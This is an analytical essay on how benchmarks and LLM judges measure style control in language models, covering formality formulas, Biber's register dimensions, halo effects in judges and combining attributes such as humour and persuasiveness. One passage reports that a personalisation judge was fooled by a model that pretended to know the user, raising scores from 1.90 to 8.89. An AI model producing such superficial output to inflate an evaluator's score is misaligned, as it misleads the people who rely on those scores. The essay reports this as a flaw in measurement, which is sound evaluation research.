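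Xu and colleagues tested three open models of seven to nine billion parameters. Gemma 2 9B averaged 0.81 with no instruction about the target, 3.10 when the prompt stated it, and 3.12 when the prompt also gave three examples. They also tried three methods that change the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it writes. These methods averaged between 1.11 and 2.56. One of them, DiffMean, scored 2.76 on the most general targets and 0.07 on the most specific, while prompting stayed close to 3 at every level. Xu and colleagues conclude that control often gets worse as targets become more specific. Their results support this for the activation methods but not for prompting, which is how most people ask for a change of style.

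To check the judge, they had people grade 432 answers. The human grades correlated with the judge's at 0.86 overall, 0.96 on the most exact targets, and 0.81 on the most general. Agreement was therefore highest on targets that a keyword search could check almost as well, and lowest, though still good, on the broad qualities that most resemble formality or politeness.

The rubric's wording is a greater worry. It reserves the top grade, a 4, for answers in which the target is the "dominant theme". That makes sense for joy, since a text can be about joy. But the theme of a formal letter about blocked drains is drains, so a judge who took the rubric literally would never give it a 4 for formality. The same judge might give a 4 to an informal essay on the value of formality.

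GenCtrl uses a neural network to rate formality from 0 to 1. The user asks for a story with a formality of, say, 0.3. If the story's rating differs from the request, the user tells the model that the story was too formal or too informal and gives both the requested and actual ratings. This continues for up to five turns. Cheng and colleagues count a formality level as controllable if at least 90 percent of conversations, each with a different opening, can get within 0.1 of it.

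When the first request contained no examples, none of the three small models tested could reach every level, and all of them leaned towards formal text. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach the whole scale by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. A model that can reach a level may still miss it when asked. The models often overshot after feedback, and even a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without examples missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random numbers.

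These errors are hard to interpret because "formality 0.3" has no meaning outside the network that produces the ratings, and people don't ask for formality by number. The examples may have helped so much because they showed the models how the network rates texts. Cheng and colleagues state that their guarantees don't carry over to another scorer, so "controllable" here means that a user can move this network's rating. The models tested in SteerEval and GenCtrl are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to what the newer models can do.

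The judge in APM rates each answer from 1 to 10 on each of the ten qualities. Spohn and colleagues had found that a judge that rated personalisation as a whole was easy to fool. When they told a model to write as if it knew the user well but gave it no information about the user, the judge's rating rose from 1.90 to 8.89.

The benchmark also links users to preferences at random. In one run, enthusiastic users might prefer persuasive answers, and in the next they might prefer casual ones, so a model can't succeed by relying on stereotypes. With the best method for inferring preferences, Qwen3.5-27B's answers were better than its ordinary ones for 1.79 users for every user whose answers got worse. When Spohn and colleagues gave the model the right style instruction, the ratio rose to 2.88, meaning that answers improved for about 74 percent of users, excluding ties.

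The second figure is more relevant to style control because it doesn't depend on guessing what the user wants. Even so, excluding ties, about a quarter of users got a worse answer. This is partly because of the test itself. Spohn and colleagues point out that a short factual question leaves little room for style, and that an ordinary answer sometimes has the preferred style by chance.

### Two formulas and three sentences

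Chang and colleagues score formality and reading difficulty with fixed formulas instead of a judge. Anyone can check the result of a formula by hand. The Flesch-Kincaid grade estimates the American school grade that a reader needs to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formality score comes from Heylighen and Dewaele (1999), in *Formality of Language*. It adds the shares of some word classes and subtracts those of others, with each share as a percentage of all words. *Measuring formality through word frequencies*, a page on Heylighen's site, gives it in this form:

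F = (nouns + adjectives + prepositions + articles − pronouns − verbs − adverbs − interjections + 100) ÷ 2

The sentence "We looked at the plan and we think it will fail" has 11 words and 11 syllables, so its grade is 0.39 × 11 + 11.8 × 1 − 15.59, or 0.5. One noun, one preposition and one article make up 27.3 percent of the words, and three pronouns and four verbs make up 63.6 percent. The formality score is therefore (27.3 − 63.6 + 100) ÷ 2, or 31.8. The table compares this sentence with two rewrites.

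| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Flesch-Kincaid grade | Formality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We looked at the plan and we think it will fail. | 11 | 11 | 0.5 | 31.8 |
| A review of the plan indicates a high probability of failure. | 11 | 19 | 9.1 | 90.9 |
| A look at the plan shows the risk of a flop. | 11 | 11 | 0.5 | 90.9 |

The sentence about "a high probability of failure" is what most people would write if asked to make the original more formal. Both scores rise steeply, although the number of words stays the same. The sentence about "a flop" gets the same formality score as the "failure" sentence, because the formula counts "flop" and "failure" only as nouns, and it is as easy to read as the original. By the formulas, it therefore satisfies a request for "more formal but no harder to read", but few readers would find it formal.

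The score also depends on which words are counted in the total. The formula in the documentation of *formality*, a software package that computes the score, divides by the number of words in the eight listed classes instead of all words. This leaves out "and" in the original sentence and lowers its score from 31.8 to 30. The documentation also quotes a warning by Heylighen and Dewaele that a sample needs a few hundred words for the score to be even minimally reliable, and that a single sentence's score is only good for illustration. This warning applies to the table above and to any benchmark that scores rewrites of a sentence or two.

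### What people perceive as formal

Heylighen and Dewaele's score is meant to measure deep formality, which is the avoidance of ambiguity, rather than surface formality, which is attention to form for its own sake. A sentence such as "She left it there yesterday" is clear only to someone who knows who "she" is, what "it" is, where "there" is and when the speaker said it. A sentence with high deep formality would state these things. The score therefore adds nouns and subtracts pronouns, whose meaning depends much more on context.

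In *Variation in the contextuality of language* (2002), Heylighen and Dewaele describe the quality their formula measures as "contextuality", the degree to which an expression depends on its context. This is a better name for it than "formality". A benchmark maker who calls the formula's result "formality" and then asks a model for "formal" text may be using the word in two senses, since the model is likely to interpret "formal" the way most people do.

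How well the score agrees with ordinary judgement depends on what one compares. *Measuring formality through word frequencies* reports that the score generally fits intuitive expectations across sources and genres, such as official documents. That comparison is easy because such genres differ in many ways at once. A benchmark usually has to compare different versions of the same short text, and the sentence about the flop suggests that the score can disagree with ordinary judgement in those cases.

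Pavlick and Tetreault (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Formality in Online Communication*, analysed how formal people find texts from four genres. They used the results to build a statistical model that predicts formality, which they tested with different sets of features and on different genres. Because this approach takes readers' impressions as the standard and uses the data to determine which features matter, it can pick up slang or anything else that readers notice. However, the resulting score doesn't show which features produced it. A high score could reflect long words, careful punctuation or a respectful greeting, and a tester would have to investigate further to find out which.

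Vocabulary clearly contributes to the impression of formality. In *Factors of Formality* (2012), Brooke and Hirst estimated how formal words are. They started with 138 informal words, such as "wuss" and "yikes", and 105 formal ones, such as "hence" and "adroitly", then looked at which other words occur in similar documents among 7.5 million blogs. They compare their technique to the factor analysis in multidimensional analysis, but they chose the seed words because they already knew them to be formal or informal. Their results show that one can extend a scale of formality from seed words to other words, but not that such a scale would emerge without them.

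According to a summary of Heylighen and Dewaele's theory on the Principia Cybernetica Web, one expression can be more formal than another, but none is absolutely formal or informal. If so, pairwise comparisons like those of Zhou and colleagues suit formality better than requests for a score of exactly 0 or 1.

### Is formality the first dimension under another name?

There is a good case that Biber's first dimension captures much of formality, although none of his dimensions has that name. The nouns, prepositions and attributive adjectives at its informational end also raise Heylighen and Dewaele's formality score, while the pronouns "I" and "you" lower that score and make a text more involved. Contractions also make a text more involved, and school textbooks have long told pupils to avoid them in formal writing. The two measures should therefore agree about most texts. Heylighen and Dewaele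 also argue that formality is the most important dimension of variation between styles or registers, and Biber's first dimension is by far his largest, so they and Biber may have found the same dimension and interpreted it differently.

Professional letters are the main evidence against this. Most people would call a business letter formal, but Biber's professional letters lie near zero on the first dimension, since their writers need "I" and "you" to address someone directly. The sentence "I would be grateful if you would let me know" has one adjective, three pronouns, five verbs and a conjunction, which gives it a formality score of 15. That is less than half the score of "We looked at the plan and we think it will fail", which most people would find much less formal. Neither Biber's first dimension nor the formality score measures the respectful distance that makes the letter formal.

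Other signs of formality belong to other dimensions. Passives and linking words such as "therefore" define the fifth dimension. Deep formality emphasizes spelling out what the reader can't infer from the situation, so it is closest in meaning to the third, which runs from elaborated to situation-dependent reference. Biber's features include no category for slang, so a slang word doesn't count as slang on any dimension.

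Formality is better described as a tendency towards one end of several dimensions than as a single dimension. Official documents are extreme on Biber's first, third and fifth dimensions, and business letters mainly on the third. A model that turns a chatty email into a courteous business letter therefore makes it more formal in a different way from one that turns it into a dense report. A tester who used the formality score or Biber's first dimension would rate the report far above the letter, even if the user wanted to write to a client and the letter was the better result.

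### The other attributes

The table below lists ten common style attributes alongside Biber's dimensions. Most of the attributes appear in the benchmarks above. Others come from *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026), which pairs attributes, such as clarity with politeness and formality with assertiveness.

| Attribute | Dimensions or features it touches | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Formality | Nouns, prepositions and few contractions (first); explicit reference (third); passives (fifth) | Partial, across three dimensions |
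| Reading difficulty | Word length (first) | One feature |
| Lexical diversity | Type/token ratio (first) | One feature |
| Length | None | None |
| Politeness | "Could" and "might" (first); "would" and "if" (fourth) | A few features |
| Clarity | Explicit reference (third); short words (first) | No dimension fits |
| Assertiveness | "Must" and "should" (fourth); "might" and "really" (first) | A few features |
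| Persuasiveness | Modals, suasive verbs and "if" (fourth) | Wording only |
| Humour | None | None |
| Sentiment | None | None |

Reading difficulty and lexical diversity correspond to single features of the first dimension. The Flesch-Kincaid grade rises with word length, which is one of Biber's 67 features, and with sentence length, which is not. A writer can therefore make a text much harder to read by joining its sentences, while hardly changing its place on the first dimension. Some benchmark makers describe the reading level in words instead of using the formula. The prompt in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026), for example, requests an elementary, intermediate or advanced version of an article and leaves the model to interpret those levels.

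Length is not one of Biber's dimensions because he counts features per thousand words, which removes its effect. It is still worth testing, since users care about it and everyone agrees on what it means to measure it. But success on a length test shows only that a model can control how much it writes.

Politeness is harder to match to a dimension because benchmarks define it differently. The prompts in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* describe polite text as respectful and considerate, "with greetings or gratitude". The rubric in *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) has separate scales for several aspects, including polite expressions, hedging, avoiding blame and emotional control. An email that begins "Hello, and thank you for your message" and then blames the recipient for a problem has the greeting and the gratitude but would score poorly on avoiding blame.

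Of these aspects, Biber's features capture hedging best. Changing "Send me the file" to "Could you send me the file?" adds a possibility modal and a second-person pronoun, which both raise the text's score for involvement. "I would be grateful if you would let me know" contains "would" twice and an "if" clause, which raise the text's score for persuasion. A polite request can therefore move a text on two dimensions, though neither measures courtesy. No feature represents thanks or respect, and whether a writer avoids blame depends on what they say about whom.

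The first dimension groups tentative and emphatic language together, so it is a poor match for assertiveness. "This might work" is tentative and "This really works" is emphatic, but "might" and "really" both push a text towards the involved end of the dimension, because speakers often hedge and emphasise in conversation. Replacing hedges with emphatic words could make a text far more assertive with little change in its score. "Must" and "should" count towards the fourth dimension, but someone can be assertive without telling anybody what to do.

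Clear writing also combines features that often don't occur together. A clear explanation identifies the things it mentions, which tends to require relative clauses and other marks of elaborated reference. It uses short, familiar words too, whereas registers with highly elaborated reference, such as official documents, use many long ones. Clarity also depends on what the reader knows. A doctor may find "myocardial infarction" clearer than "heart trouble", but a patient may not.

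Biber's features don't measure sentiment. "The food was really great" and "The food was really awful" have the same score on all 67 of them, including word length. The features are little better at detecting humour. Humorous writing lies near the middle of his dimensions, and a joke usually depends on an unexpected meaning that a count of pronouns or passives can't detect. Benchmarks still have good reason to include both attributes, because people ask for funny and cheerful texts. But evidence about register can't show whether a model controls humour or sentiment well, so a tester needs readers or an LLM judge.

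Some of Biber's dimensions also lack a matching attribute. None of the ten attributes corresponds to the second dimension, which separates fiction from every other register, even though "tell it as a story" is an ordinary request. None isolates the fifth dimension either, though an editor might ask for fewer passives. A tester who relies on the usual attributes could miss a model's weaknesses on both dimensions.

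### Persuasive wording and persuaded readers

Persuasiveness looks like the best match in the table, since Biber's fourth dimension has "persuasion" in its name. But the word can refer to the wording of a text, to the impression it makes, or to its effect on what readers believe. Imagine two appeals from a charity for the homeless:

- "You should give, and we would ask you to do so if you can."
- "Last winter, forty people slept in the station. Ten pounds buys one of them a bed tonight."

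The appeal that begins "You should give" contains a necessity modal, a prediction modal, a suasive verb, an infinitive and an "if" clause, which are five of the six kinds of feature on Biber's fourth dimension. The appeal about the station contains none of them. A tester who used that dimension to measure persuasiveness would rank the station appeal far below the other, though I expect it would raise at least as much money.

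Biber's fourth dimension measures overt persuasion reasonably well, which is all its label covers. If a user wants a draft to read more like an editorial, it is sensible to check for a higher score on this dimension. The score is misleading only when a tester takes it as evidence that the draft is more convincing.

An LLM judge rates the impression a text makes, which is closer to what most users mean but still isn't the text's effect on readers. In Spohn and colleagues' analysis, "persuasive" and "opinionated" load on the same component (0.61 and 0.57), while "non-judgmental" loads in the opposite direction. Their judge thus tended to rate chatbot responses as persuasive when they expressed strong opinions. Such a judge might underrate the appeal about the station, which states two facts and leaves the conclusion to the reader.

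To measure whether a text persuades people, a tester would have to ask for their opinions before and after they read it, or count how many donate. The result would depend on the readers as well as the writing, because the same argument can convince some people and annoy others. Such a test is therefore a poor way to measure whether a model can adjust its style, though it is the only direct way to find out if the adjustment achieved what the user wanted.

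## How much do style attributes overlap in human writing?

People who write formally are often also polite. A tester who measures both attributes has to know how strongly they correlate and why.

### Three sources of overlap

Two attributes may share linguistic features. The overlap is clearest when it follows from how the features are calculated. *Personalized Text Generation with Fine-Grained Linguistic Control* (Alhafni, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark for which researchers took blogs and reviews by 251 authors and recorded features such as the number of words, the number of sentences, the Flesch-Kincaid grade and the frequency of each word class. In one experiment, the researchers changed the target for a single feature and kept the others the same.

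Suppose a text has 100 words in five sentences, and the new target is 140 words in five sentences. The average sentence grows from 20 words to 28, which adds 0.39 × 8, or 3.1, to the reading grade. To keep the grade steady, the writer would have to cut about 0.26 syllables per word. The 40 extra words must also raise the counts of some word classes, such as nouns or verbs. Each target covered a range of values, which leaves room for only small changes. Alhafni and colleagues checked only whether the chosen feature moved in the right direction, so their success rates don't measure changes in the other features.

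Attributes can also overlap because the same situations call for both. A job application is usually formal and polite because the writer wants something from a stranger, even though avoiding slang and thanking the reader are separate choices. This overlap depends on the collection of texts. Formality and politeness might hardly correlate at all in a corpus full of solicitors' letters threatening legal action, which are formal but not especially polite, and notes asking a flatmate to feed the cat, which can be polite in casual language.

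Finally, the overlap may come from the judge. If one judge scores both politeness and formality, a courteous greeting may raise the formality score of an otherwise casual email. The scores then correlate more strongly than the qualities do. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, cite a 1920 study by Edward Thorndike in which ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which Thorndike thought unreasonably high.

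The source of an overlap matters when a model fails to separate two attributes. If the overlap is arithmetic, no writer could separate them either. If it arises because the attributes occur in the same situations, some combinations are rare, but a skilled writer can still produce them. If the judge creates the overlap, it isn't in the texts.

### Fifteen styles in the same texts

*Style is NOT a single variable* (Kang and Hovy, 2021) is one of the broadest studies of how styles combine. Its benchmark, XSLUE, covers 15 styles, which Kang and Hovy chose because other researchers had studied them widely and published enough labelled examples.

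| Group | Styles |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal | Formality, politeness |
| Figurative | Humour, sarcasm, metaphor |
| Affective | Emotion, offence, romance, sentiment |
| Personal | Age, ethnicity, gender, education level, country, political view |

The personal styles are facts about the writer, so they differ in kind from the attributes a user asks a model to raise or lower.

Most of the existing datasets had labels for only one style, so they couldn't show which styles occur together. Kang and Hovy therefore asked crowd workers to label 500 texts for all 15 styles. Half the texts came from the existing datasets, and half were tweets chosen for their variety. Five people labelled each text, and the final label was the one most of them chose.

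The workers agreed much more on some styles than on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, they reached 0.81 for sentiment, 0.75 for politeness, 0.48 for formality and 0.37 for humour. Random disagreement weakens correlations, so disagreement about which texts are formal may make formality look more independent of other styles than it is.

Five hundred texts were too few for statistically significant results. For their main analysis, Kang and Hovy trained a classifier on all the datasets together and used it to estimate the probability of each of 53 labels, such as "polite" and "impolite", for a million tweets. They then correlated every pair of labels.

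Polite tweets tended to be happy and inoffensive, angry tweets offensive, and humorous tweets excited or negative. Formal tweets resembled the writing of people with a master's degree. Two annotators rated the plausibility of such links at 4.18 out of 5 on average, but a plausible link may still be weak.

Kang and Hovy's examples of strongly correlated pairs do not include formality and politeness. They had grouped the two because both concern relations between people, but when they grouped the labels by correlation, "polite" joined "happy", "positive" and "in control". On Twitter, politeness seems to have more to do with cheerfulness than with formality. I expect a different result for business letters, whose writers often have to be polite about unwelcome news.

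The classifier is the main weakness of this evidence. Kang and Hovy measured its accuracy with F1, which penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels. For formality, it scored 89.9 out of 100 on texts from the original formality dataset but only 35.0 on the 500 shared texts. For politeness, its score dropped only from 71.2 to 64.4. The results from the tweets are therefore much more trustworthy for politeness than for formality.

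The same classifier also scored every style, so some of the correlations may come from the classifier rather than the tweets. Kang and Hovy found similar tendencies in the labels people gave the 500 texts, which is reassuring. But they labelled all 15 styles of a text together, so a halo effect could have influenced their labels. Statistical significance doesn't help here, because with a million tweets even a correlation of 0.002 passes the usual test.

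### Combining contradictory styles

Kang and Hovy also tested how well a model combines styles that seldom occur together. They steered GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with their classifiers. The method multiplies GPT-2's probability for a text by the classifiers' probabilities for the requested labels, so it favours text that is both likely and apparently in the right style. People then rated, from 1 to 5, how well the output expressed the requested styles.

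| Combination | Correlation score in tweets | Rating of generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and polite | 0.58 | 3.11 |
| Negative and impolite | 0.63 | 2.89 |
| Positive and impolite | 0.21 | 2.45 |
| Negative and polite | 0.17 | 2.52 |

The correlation scores are safest to read as a ranking. If the probabilities of "polite" and "impolite" added up to 1, a correlation of 0.58 between "positive" and "polite" would imply a correlation of −0.58 between "positive" and "impolite". Kang and Hovy report 0.21 for the latter pair, so either the classifier scored the two labels separately or the numbers are on some other scale.

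The combinations that are common in tweets received an average rating of 3.00, and the uncommon ones 2.49. The labels positive, negative, polite and impolite each appear once in the common combinations and once in the uncommon ones, so GPT-2's general weakness at negative and impolite text can't explain the gap. When Kang and Hovy requested one style at a time, negative text got 2.4 and impolite text 2.8, compared with 3.4 for positive and 3.6 for polite text.

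Kang and Hovy's conclusion that the uncommon combinations are naturally contradictory is too strong. "I'm afraid the soup was cold, but thank you for replacing it so quickly" is a polite complaint, and friends often praise each other rudely. The classifiers may have caused part of the problem. If the politeness classifier responds to cheerful words, a request for polite and negative text pushes GPT-2 toward both cheerful and negative words. The politeness classifier certainly responded to things other than politeness. Its training examples came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites popular with programmers, so the text GPT-2 wrote under its influence contained many technical terms, such as "3D" and "bugs".

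### The multitrait-multimethod table

Campbell and Fiske devised a table that can help separate real overlap from overlap that the measurement creates. They assume that every score reflects both a trait, the quality the researcher wants to measure, and the method of measuring it. To tell these influences apart, the researcher needs at least two traits and two methods, and then correlates every score with every other.

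Suppose a tester collects 300 emails written by people and wants to score each one for formality and politeness. The tester can either count features, using Heylighen and Dewaele's formula for formality and the rate of expressions such as "please" and "thank you" for politeness, or ask an LLM judge to rate each email from 1 to 10 on both attributes. The correlations in this table are invented.

| | Formality, count | Politeness, count | Formality, judge | Politeness, judge |
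|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality, count | (0.90) | | | |
| Politeness, count | 0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Formality, judge | 0.55 | 0.25 | (0.90) | |
| Politeness, judge | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 | (0.88) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure is. To estimate reliability, the tester could ask the judge to rate each email twice, or compare the counts from the two halves of each email.

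Campbell and Fiske suggest four checks. One is for convergent validity, and the others are for discriminant validity:

- Different measures of the same attribute should agree. The count and the judge correlate at 0.55 for formality and 0.50 for politeness, which is moderate agreement.
- They should agree better than measures that differ in both attribute and method. Both figures are higher than 0.25 and 0.30, so the measures pass.
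- They should also agree better than measures of different attributes that use the same method. The counts pass, because they correlate with each other at only 0.20. The judge fails, because its two ratings correlate at 0.80.
- The attributes should show the same pattern of correlations whichever method the tester uses. This check needs at least three attributes, because two attributes have only one correlation between them for each method.

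The correlation of 0.80 between the judge's formality and politeness ratings is a sign that it can't distinguish the two. Its formality rating of an email predicts its politeness rating almost as well as it predicts a second formality rating of the same email. Correcting for random error, by dividing 0.80 by the square root of 0.90 × 0.88, raises the correlation to 0.90.

The 0.80 correlation alone would be weak evidence, because formal emails might really be more polite. But then the judge's formality rating should also correlate strongly with the politeness count, and that correlation is only 0.25. Some doubt remains, because counting "please" and "thank you" is a crude measure of politeness, which would weaken its correlation with any other measure. Human ratings would be a useful third method, ideally with different people rating each attribute.

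The other sources of overlap would produce different patterns. If the tester counted "would" toward both politeness and formality, the correlation of 0.20 between the counts would probably rise. If people tended to be formal and polite on the same occasions, all four correlations between different attributes would be high. These patterns can be hard to tell apart, because a judge may notice "would" as well, and the shared feature would then also raise some of the correlations between counts and ratings.

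Real tables can look worse than the invented one. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates for courtesy, honesty and other traits. The courtesy and honesty ratings correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as their reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.80. But the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of the same trait, partly because the test's own reliability was 0.28.

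Some researchers replace the comparisons with a fixed threshold. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which language models answered two personality questionnaires. A trait passed if the correlation between the two questionnaires' measures of it exceeded the relevant correlations with other traits by more than 0.40 on average. If we used only the correlations between counts and ratings, formality in the example would fail this test, because 0.55 exceeds the average of 0.25 and 0.30 by only 0.275. But a fixed threshold ignores how closely the attributes are related in people's writing. If two attributes really correlated at 0.8, even perfect measures of them would fail, because two perfect measures of the same attribute would correlate at 1, which is only 0.2 higher.

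The methods also have to be different enough. Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Two LLM judges with similar training are fairly similar methods, so their agreement is closer to reliability. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes testing language models with a multitrait-multimethod table whose methods include direct questions, paraphrases and other languages. The same concern applies there, because paraphrasing a question may change the method much less than asking it in Bengali instead of English.

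The tester should also correlate scores across texts rather than across models. Kearns found that larger models do better on many benchmarks, so they could also be better at controlling both formality and politeness. Scores across models would then correlate even if the two attributes had nothing in common.

### Do LLM judges confuse attributes?

The evidence on real LLM judges is mixed. One way to test them is to alter a single quality of a text and see which scores change. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) did this in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* They sorted the usual criteria for judging generated text into 11 aspects and devised 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at a particular aspect. They concluded that language models confuse the criteria. They had suspected vague definitions might be responsible, so they wrote clearer ones before the test, but the confusion remained.

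A judge's score on one criterion can also change because of the other criteria it scores at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this "rubric interference." For example, a judge might rate an email 6 for formality when that is the only question, but rate the same email 8 when it also has to rate politeness.

Asking a judge about one attribute at a time prevents questions about other attributes from influencing its answer. The experiments in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) mainly use separate judgements for this reason. However, the other qualities are still present in the text. A judge that rates only formality still reads "thank you so much for your help", and may give a higher rating because of it.

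LLM judges may nevertheless be less prone to halo effects than people. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares them on two sets of student essays that human raters had already scored for several traits. Good writers tend to do well on everything, so trait scores can correlate strongly without a halo effect. The paper therefore uses "residual halo", roughly the correlation that remains after a statistical model allows for the quality of the essays.

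| | Median LLM judge | Range of LLM judges | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set of essays | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Second set of essays | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge had a larger halo effect than the worse of the two human raters, but this result depends heavily on the statistical model. When the researchers fitted the model to the human scores alone, the same people's residual halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26. An earlier comparison, planned in advance, suggested the opposite, but it used different essays for judges and people, and the researchers now consider it uninterpretable. These results show that people's ratings aren't a perfect standard for checking a judge, but they don't measure how well a judge separates formality from politeness, because essay traits differ from style attributes.

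A judge can also miss the quality it is supposed to score. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven LLM judges on small edits to texts. Some edits changed only the register, which should not affect the verdict, and others changed something that should. Human annotators decided which way the verdict should move. The judges scored 0.945 for stability under the register edits but 0.319 for responsiveness to the other edits.

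The judges tended to notice when a claim was broadened to cover more cases, but often missed when it was made more certain. Changing "this may help some patients" to "this may help most patients" broadens the claim, while changing it to "this will help some patients" makes it more certain. A judge with this weakness would be a poor choice for measuring assertiveness, because it could score consistently and agree with other judges while missing the change the user asked for.

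The choice of scale and prompt also affects scores. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models as judges on tasks that included rating sentences for sentiment and toxicity. Changing only the rating scale shifted the measured bias by up to 0.93 points, which is a problem when comparing scores from studies that used different scales. Such a shift needn't create an overlap between attributes, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlations unchanged. Vaugrante and Hagendorff still consider LLM judges broadly trustworthy in aggregate.

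### One label for several constructs

In the invented table, the two measures of formality correlated at only 0.55. One of them may be a bad measure, or they may measure different qualities that are both called formality. In the second case, treating them as one quality would be the opposite mistake to counting one quality twice.

In *On the Complexity of Discourse Complexity*, Biber (1992) examined a similar problem with "discourse complexity", which linguists had often treated as a single scale. He measured 33 grammatical markers of complexity in 23 spoken and written registers to find which groupings of the markers best fitted the texts.

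If complexity were a single factor, the correlation between any two features that mark it would be the product of their loadings. In an invented example, two kinds of subordinate clause correlate with each other at 0.6, and so do two ways of adding detail to a noun, but each kind of clause correlates with each way of adding detail at only 0.1. With a single factor, 0.6 × 0.6 would have to equal 0.1 × 0.1, because both would be the product of all four loadings. They are 0.36 and 0.01, so no set of loadings can fit. Two factors that correlate with each other at about 0.17 reproduce the correlations exactly.

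Biber judged a model with five dimensions to be the most adequate of those he considered. One dimension covers passives, and another he called "integrated structure". Two more concern structural elaboration, one of what the text refers to and the other of its "framing". The fifth combines reduced structure with reduced specificity. A different list of markers might have produced a different number of dimensions, but later work on other texts supports his main conclusion that complexity is more than one thing. In *Comparing theory-based models of grammatical complexity in student writing*, Biber, Larsson and colleagues studied university students, both native and non-native speakers of English. They also found that they had to treat complexity as multidimensional and distinguish structures by both their type and their function in the sentence.

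Biber (1992) also found that spoken registers all followed one major pattern of complexity and differed only in how far they followed it, whereas written registers were complex in different ways. A single complexity score might therefore rank conversations and speeches sensibly, but it could give two written texts the same score for different reasons.

When a user asks for a more complex paragraph, one model might add clauses: "The trial failed because the patients who had enrolled stopped taking the drug when they felt better." Another might pack the details around nouns: "Poor patient adherence after early symptom improvement caused the failure of the trial." A tester who counts subordinate clauses would credit only the first model, and one who counts nouns and adjectives would prefer the second. Both models did what the user asked, but a tester would have to report the two kinds of complexity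 separately to show that.

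## Does weaker control over two attributes at once show a limit of the model?

A language model that can control humour and persuasiveness separately often does worse when a user sets a level for both. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* reports this result for small and medium-sized models and concludes that current models struggle to combine styles. Some of the loss comes from the models, but overlap between the attributes, errors by the judge or the scoring method could also lower the scores. The experiment lacks the controls to show how much each contributes.

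### Three pairs of attributes at five levels

The researchers paired humour with persuasiveness, clarity with politeness, and formality with assertiveness. They prompted the models for each attribute at a level from 0 ("no presence") to 4 ("maximal presence"). The models had three tasks, with 75 prompts for each: arguing for a claim, continuing a short story, and describing structured data. One data item consists only of the name "Sundiata Gaines" and the words "TEAM" and "Georgia".

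To test one attribute, the researchers had a model write five texts for the same prompt, one at each level. GPT-4.1 then compared every pair of texts, in both orders, and picked the one with more of the attribute. The wins give a ranking, which the researchers compared with the requested order using Spearman's rank correlation. For five texts without ties, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 20

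A perfect ranking has a correlation of 1. If two neighbouring levels swap places, each is off by one rank, and the correlation is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. If levels 0 and 4 swap places, it is 1 − 32/20, or −0.6. Random orders average 0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A model's control score for an attribute is its average correlation over the 75 prompts.

The researchers ran the two-attribute test in two versions. In the fixed version, the five texts had different requested levels of, for example, formality, but the same requested level of assertiveness. The researchers repeated this for each level of assertiveness and averaged the results. In the random version, they chose the level of assertiveness at random for each text.

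The comparisons were pairwise because judges did badly when they ranked all five texts at once. In a trial with another judge, Qwen 72B ranked the first text it read as the least funny in 67 percent of cases, when chance would give 20 percent.

Three people each checked six of GPT-4.1's rankings, one per attribute, and agreed (1 point), somewhat agreed (0.5) or disagreed (0). GPT-4.1 scored 14 out of 18. This is a weak test, because people who see a ranking first may accept an order they would not have chosen. Each ranking also covered only one attribute, so the check provides no evidence on whether GPT-4.1 can rank texts by humour when their persuasiveness varies too.

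### How much control the models lost

The table averages the reported correlations over all six attributes and all three tasks.

| Model | One attribute | Second attribute fixed | Second attribute random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Control weakened on average in all three models, but by widely varying amounts. In arguments, Llama's control of formality fell from 0.92 to 0.56 when assertiveness was set at a fixed level, and to 0.41 when it was set at random levels. Gemma's fell only from 0.98 to 0.97 and 0.92 in the same two conditions.

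Llama had no control of clarity in arguments, even when clarity was the only attribute requested. It scored −0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.52 across prompts, which is almost exactly what shuffling the texts would produce. Its control of politeness in arguments stayed at 0.76 when the researchers added a fixed level of clarity. This does not necessarily show that Llama can combine the two attributes, because the clarity level may have had no effect on the texts.

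Adding a second attribute sometimes improved control. It did so for a Llama with 3 billion parameters, one of three smaller models also tested. When that model described structured data, its control of formality rose from 0.59 to 0.72 with assertiveness at a fixed level, and to 0.85 when that level was 4.

For the three larger models, the researchers ran 108 significance tests, half for each version of the experiment. Control was significantly weaker with two attributes in 95 of them, at the 5 percent level. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect only losses. The results also depend heavily on how often a model achieves a perfect ranking, because the researchers first applied Fisher's transformation, which stretches the scale near its ends. It turns a correlation of 0.5 into 0.55, 0.9 into 1.47, and a perfect 1 into infinity. The researchers report averages as high as 7.63, so they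 must have replaced infinity with some large number.

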